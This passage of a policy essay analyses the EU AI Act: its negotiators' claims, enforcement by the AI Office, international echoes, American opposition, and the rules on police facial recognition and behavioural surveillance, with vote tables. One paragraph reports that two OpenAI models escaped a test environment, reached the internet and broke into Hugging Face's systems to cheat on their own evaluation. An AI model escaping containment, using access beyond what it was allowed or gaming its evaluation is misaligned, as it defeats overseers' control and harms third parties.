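There is little public record of Lagodinsky presenting the Act outside the EU, though he may have spoken at events that nobody wrote up. The Hong Kong office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation published a profile of him as one of the Act's negotiators. In 2022, the same office held webinars on the draft law with speakers from Asia and Australia. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, took part, but the programme in the foundation's *Regulating AI* does not list Lagodinsky.

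Benifei has been a more visible ambassador for the Act. In Washington in September 2025, he said that it sets rules for products entering the European market, "which means that it regulates the developers everywhere in the world", according to RegulatingAI (2025). This is fair if "everywhere" means every developer who wants European customers. A company in California that offers a GPAI model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris, and under Article 54 must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact. The open-source exemption also covers this requirement.

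Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover some models that companies never release and use only themselves. The question became urgent in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If the duties began only with a public release, they would not cover accidents like this.

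The duties for new general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

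The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when these powers began. They can read documents and question a company's tests, but they will struggle to repeat those tests for every leading model. The AI Office has since opened several channels for complaints, including one for companies that build on someone else's model (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement. Speaking to Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei also called for new rules on who pays when AI causes harm, since the Commission had withdrawn its proposed liability directive.

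It is harder to judge whether other governments followed Europe. The Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025) suggested that the Act could become a template for other states. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on AI in sensitive fields and requires labels on generated content. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These laws resemble the European one, but the legislators had their own reasons to act. Japan instead passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines.

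The EU also made less use of its lead than it could have. Zenner said in DIGITIMES's *From Brussels to the world* that the Act's negotiators had no part in the G7 and G20 talks on AI or in the EU's technology council with the United States. He blamed this on the Commission having grown too large and its departments working in isolation.

### American opposition

The United States has since become openly hostile to European rules on technology. Vice President JD Vance attacked them at a summit in Paris in February 2025. A month later Benifei was the first signatory of a letter from MEPs who feared the code of practice was becoming too weak, and he told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed. According to Uuk, in autumn 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible for technology, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American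 resistance. The EU also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with twenty other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

Lagodinsky's case for the Act does not require American consent, because the EU can set conditions for its own market, but his hopes for Europe's role in the world depend more on the United States. Most of the leading developers are based there, so an international agreement without American participation would leave out much of what it was supposed to control. American pressure can also weaken the rules inside Europe, through a softer code or timid enforcement, and a developer that dislikes the rules can delay its newest model for European users.

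Lagodinsky did not mention the United States in his speech or statement of March 2024, but it was one of his main concerns at the Brussels panel in December 2025. He said that President Trump and Elon Musk had helped to destroy the trust that Europe's reliance on American partners depended on, and that the large technology companies had also lost trust by silently complying with the administration. He argued that if a European power grid kept its data on Microsoft's cloud, a future American government could order the company to cut off access. Microsoft's representative, Quang-Minh Lepescheux, acknowledged the risk and said the company was taking substantial measures to protect European customers from possible sanctions.

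Lagodinsky rejected isolation and admitted that he had no clear solution. His wealth fund would not be enough by itself, since a European AI company with public shareholders may still rent its computing power from an American cloud. The gigafactories he doubts are at least meant to reduce that dependence, although they would also run largely on American chips.

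## Facial recognition, behavioural surveillance and the Greens' vote

Lagodinsky named two gaps in his speech, but only the one on facial recognition came from the trilogue. Parliament's June 2023 position had included a ban on live facial recognition in public, but its members had voted down a ban on using AI to observe people's behaviour.

### What Parliament had wanted

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually without their involvement. Software turns each face in a camera image into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for people on a list, and reports a match if two sets are similar enough. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the phone only checks that the user is its owner. The Act distinguishes live identification, including identification after a short delay, from later searches of recordings.

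Parliament's 2023 position would have banned anyone from using live identification in publicly accessible places. Members rejected the EPP's proposed exceptions by 335 votes to 235 (Euronews, 2023). Police could still have searched recordings to prosecute serious crimes if a judge authorised it, according to *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023). So even Parliament had not asked for the "complete ban" on facial recognition whose absence Lagodinsky regretted.

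Behavioural surveillance software can alert an operator when somebody runs, falls, loiters or leaves a bag behind, without identifying them. An amendment published by the European Parliament (2023) would have banned AI for "detecting, monitoring or analysing the behaviour" of people at a distance in publicly accessible places. Members of Greens/EFA, The Left and the Social Democrats signed it. Parliament rejected it by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023).

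Lagodinsky blurred this difference in his speech. He said the law was weaker than "we, as this Parliament" had wished, then named both bans as things "we would have loved to see". The second "we" can mean Parliament when it refers to the ban on live facial recognition, but only his group and its allies when it refers to the ban on behavioural surveillance.

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
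|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions and stricter conditions |
| Live identification by others, such as shops | High-risk | Banned | High-risk |
| Police searches of recordings | High-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | High-risk, with authorisation in some cases |
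| Observing behaviour in public places | No ban | No ban | No ban |

### Live identification by the police

Under Article 5, police may identify people live in public places only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to find missing persons, or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
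- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of sixteen kinds of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only after their country passes a law that allows live identification. Each country may permit only some of the purposes, add stricter conditions or keep the complete ban.

Suppose such a law exists, and police believe a kidnapper will take a child through a railway station this afternoon. The police must have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights and registered it in the EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later. They then ask a judge or an independent administrative authority for permission, which must limit the search to certain people, places and times. If there is no time to wait, they may start at once and ask within 24 hours, but they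 must stop and delete the results if permission is refused.

The software then compares every face in the station with photographs of the child and the kidnapper. Police may not arrest someone, or take any other decision with adverse legal effects on them, solely because of a match. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities each time they use the system.

In a press statement published by Greens/EFA, Lagodinsky rightly claimed that the Act substantially improved on the Commission's proposal on facial recognition. The Commission would have allowed live searches for suspects in 32 kinds of crime, requiring only that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Its proposal had no 24-hour deadline or rights assessment, and did not require the police to get authorisation to search recordings.

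### Searches of recordings

Police have much more freedom with recordings. Article 26 lets them search footage for a suspect in any criminal offence. They need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, but can request it up to 48 hours after they start. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.

If a camera films a man stealing a bicycle, for example, police can compare his face with their database without authorisation. If they already know who he is and want to trace him through footage from the whole city, they need authorisation. Article 26 forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

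A recording can reveal as much as a live camera, including who attended a demonstration and whom they met there. But these safeguards are part of the postponed high-risk rules and do not apply before December 2027, and police forces with older systems may have until August 2030. In the meantime, the EU's data protection directive for the police requires biometric identification to be strictly necessary, and national law sets the details.

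### Whether mass surveillance is still possible

Lagodinsky told the chamber that "indiscriminate mass surveillance is no more possible". Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat, similarly counted indiscriminate biometric recognition among the prohibited uses. Van Sparrentak was more cautious, praising the "clear limits" on facial recognition, and in its press release on the vote, the European Parliament also announced "limits" on police use.

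Breyer directly contradicted his colleague later in the same debate, according to the European Parliament's record. He asked members to imagine a Europe that scans faces everywhere on the principle of *einer gesucht, alle überwacht* (one person wanted, everyone watched) and reports people to the police for unusual behaviour. He said the Act doesn't forbid governments from doing any of this, and meticulously regulates how to introduce it.

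Lagodinsky can rely on the word "indiscriminate" for live facial recognition. Police may not identify every passer-by, store their movements and look for a reason afterwards. They need a particular target, a permitted purpose, limits on place and time, and approval from someone outside the force. If a country has passed no law authorising live identification, its police may not use it at all.

Patrick Breyer can answer that the camera still scans everybody to find one person, and that there is always someone to look for. In *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act*, he wrote that over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, but he gave no source. He concluded that governments could use these grounds to place any public space under permanent surveillance.

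This does not follow from the number alone, because police would have to persuade a judge that scanning a given square is strictly necessary to find a particular person. A foreign warrant with no clue to the suspect's whereabouts should not be enough. But the Act sets no maximum number of names, cameras or days, and does not forbid renewals, so a lenient authority could approve a long list of names for a busy station and keep renewing the approval. Breyer overstates what the text permits, but he is right that the protection depends heavily on who applies it.

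Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independent, recalled that Spain had spied on Catalans with the Pegasus spyware, and asked how anyone could believe that governments had introduced the exceptions in good faith.

Innocent people may also have to deal with false alarms, which Breyer said could reach 99%. Even fairly accurate software can produce that figure, because wanted people are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, that one of them is wanted, and that the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. It will raise about

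100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms

and at most one correct one, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. If it were ten times as accurate, the share would still be about 91%. The Act prevents an automatic arrest in these cases, but an officer may still stop the person and ask for identification.

Lagodinsky's claim is weakest on behavioural surveillance, where he had conceded a gap earlier in the same sentence. Article 5 does not stop a city from connecting every camera in its centre to software that reports unusual movements day and night. If the software does not identify people, infer their emotions or sort them by sensitive traits, it often will not count as high-risk either. Such a system would watch everyone without a particular target, which most people would call indiscriminate mass surveillance. He could accurately have said that the Act ends untargeted live facial recognition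 by the police.

### How governments have used the exceptions

Germany has since decided to use the exceptions. In July 2026 the Bundestag backed a government bill that lets the federal police use live facial recognition in special situations of danger at railway stations and other places they are responsible for, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The bill also provides a legal basis for software that automatically detects threats in video, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

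The bill needed an absolute majority of 316 votes, and the investigative outlet Correctiv reported that fewer members than that had been present for the earlier vote. The Bundestag therefore held a roll-call vote without debate on 25 September (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). This time the bill won the necessary majority (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, also approved it (Abendzeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

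Breyer can fairly say he predicted this. In June 2023 he warned that governments use such exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws, and in the March 2024 debate he named Friedrich Merz as a politician who wanted biometric mass surveillance. Merz became chancellor in 2025, and his government introduced the bill. But the federal police had tested facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, years before the Act, so Germany might have passed a similar law without it, perhaps with fewer conditions.

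The Act also restricts the German law. According to Biometric Update, the law allows live facial recognition when there is an urgent danger to the state or to an individual. Danger to the state is not one of the three purposes in Article 5, so police should be able to rely on it only if there is also a threat to life or safety, or of terrorism. The Act places no comparable restriction on the automated threat detection. When the Bundestag approved the bill, Lagodinsky's party questioned the legal status of live facial recognition, and The Left warned that excessive surveillance could become normal.

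The Bundesrat has also proposed letting police search publicly accessible images online for faces. Article 5 prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, so the police would need a method that does not depend on such a database.

In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, whose government the Pirates had singled out as illiberal, passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a march is not one of the sixteen kinds of crime for which Article 5 allows police to identify suspects live, so identifying participants live on that ground would breach the article. But if police search recordings afterwards, the safeguards in Article 26 will protect participants only once they take effect.

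### The vote of 13 March 2024

Parliament voted once on the whole agreement, so members could not accept the rules for general-purpose models while rejecting the exceptions for the police. The group totals below come from a compilation of European Parliament data.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Social Democrats (S&D) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
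| Renew Europe (liberals) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-attached | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| **Total** | **523** | **46** | **49** | **87** |

Lagodinsky voted for the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). The six members of his group who voted against it were Benoît Biteau, Damien Carême and four Pirates: Patrick Breyer from Germany, and Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa from Czechia.

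Biteau and Carême were French and did not belong to the Pirates. Most of the group's other French members voted for the Act, so the two were not following a national line. The roll call does not record their reasons, which may have differed from the Pirates' objections. Three months later, Carême was re-elected on the list of La France insoumise, which belongs to The Left.

The Pirates had announced their opposition in advance. In a statement by the European Pirates (2024), Kolaja blamed national governments for inserting a section that in effect legalised "widespread snooping" with biometric cameras. He also saw merits in the Act, having earlier welcomed its ban on social scoring and negotiated its rules for e-proctoring software, which watches students during online exams and may mistake noise in a corridor for cheating. Like Lagodinsky, he weighed gains against losses, but he concluded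 that "the negatives outweigh the positives". Breyer rejected any such trade-off, saying that defending democracy against a high-tech surveillance state was "not negotiable".

The Left shared the objection to surveillance. Like Ernst, Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese member, attacked the long list of exceptions, which she said legitimised the practices they covered. But the group also raised economic objections that the Pirates did not. Pereira expected employers to use AI to exploit workers more, and called for shorter working hours and higher wages, while Konečná complained that the profits of the richest had come before safety. Members with these concerns had less reason to value the gains Lagodinsky listed.

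MEPs who shared concerns about surveillance voted differently on the Act. The Greens Pierrette Herzberger-Fofana and Thomas Waitz, the Social Democrat Pierre Larrouturou and Martina Michels of The Left had all signed the 2023 amendment against observing behaviour. Michels abstained, while the other three voted for the Act. Hahn, who shared the regret about live surveillance but also feared that the law would slow innovation, abstained as well. Some members of the majority liked the exceptions. Lacapelle, who voted for the Act with most of his far-right group, welcomed police use of AI to search for kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats.

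The Greens and the Pirates also disagreed about what rejecting the Act would have achieved. Rejection would not have banned facial recognition anywhere. Police would have remained subject to national law and the data protection directive, with no EU list of permitted purposes. In Amnesty International's *EU*, a statement on the trilogue deal, Mher Hakobyan said that the institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" in all 27 member states. But the Act does not itself authorise this surveillance, since every government still needs its own law. On facial recognition alone, therefore, the Act was better than no Act unless its exceptions encourage governments to do what they would otherwise have avoided. Breyer believed they would, and the German law is consistent with his view but cannot prove it.

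If all 58 Greens who supported the Act had voted against it, it would still have passed by 465 votes to 104, so Breyer and his colleagues could register a protest without putting the rest of the law at risk. Lagodinsky was one of the negotiators, and would have found it harder to reconcile a vote against the Act with the improvements he claimed.
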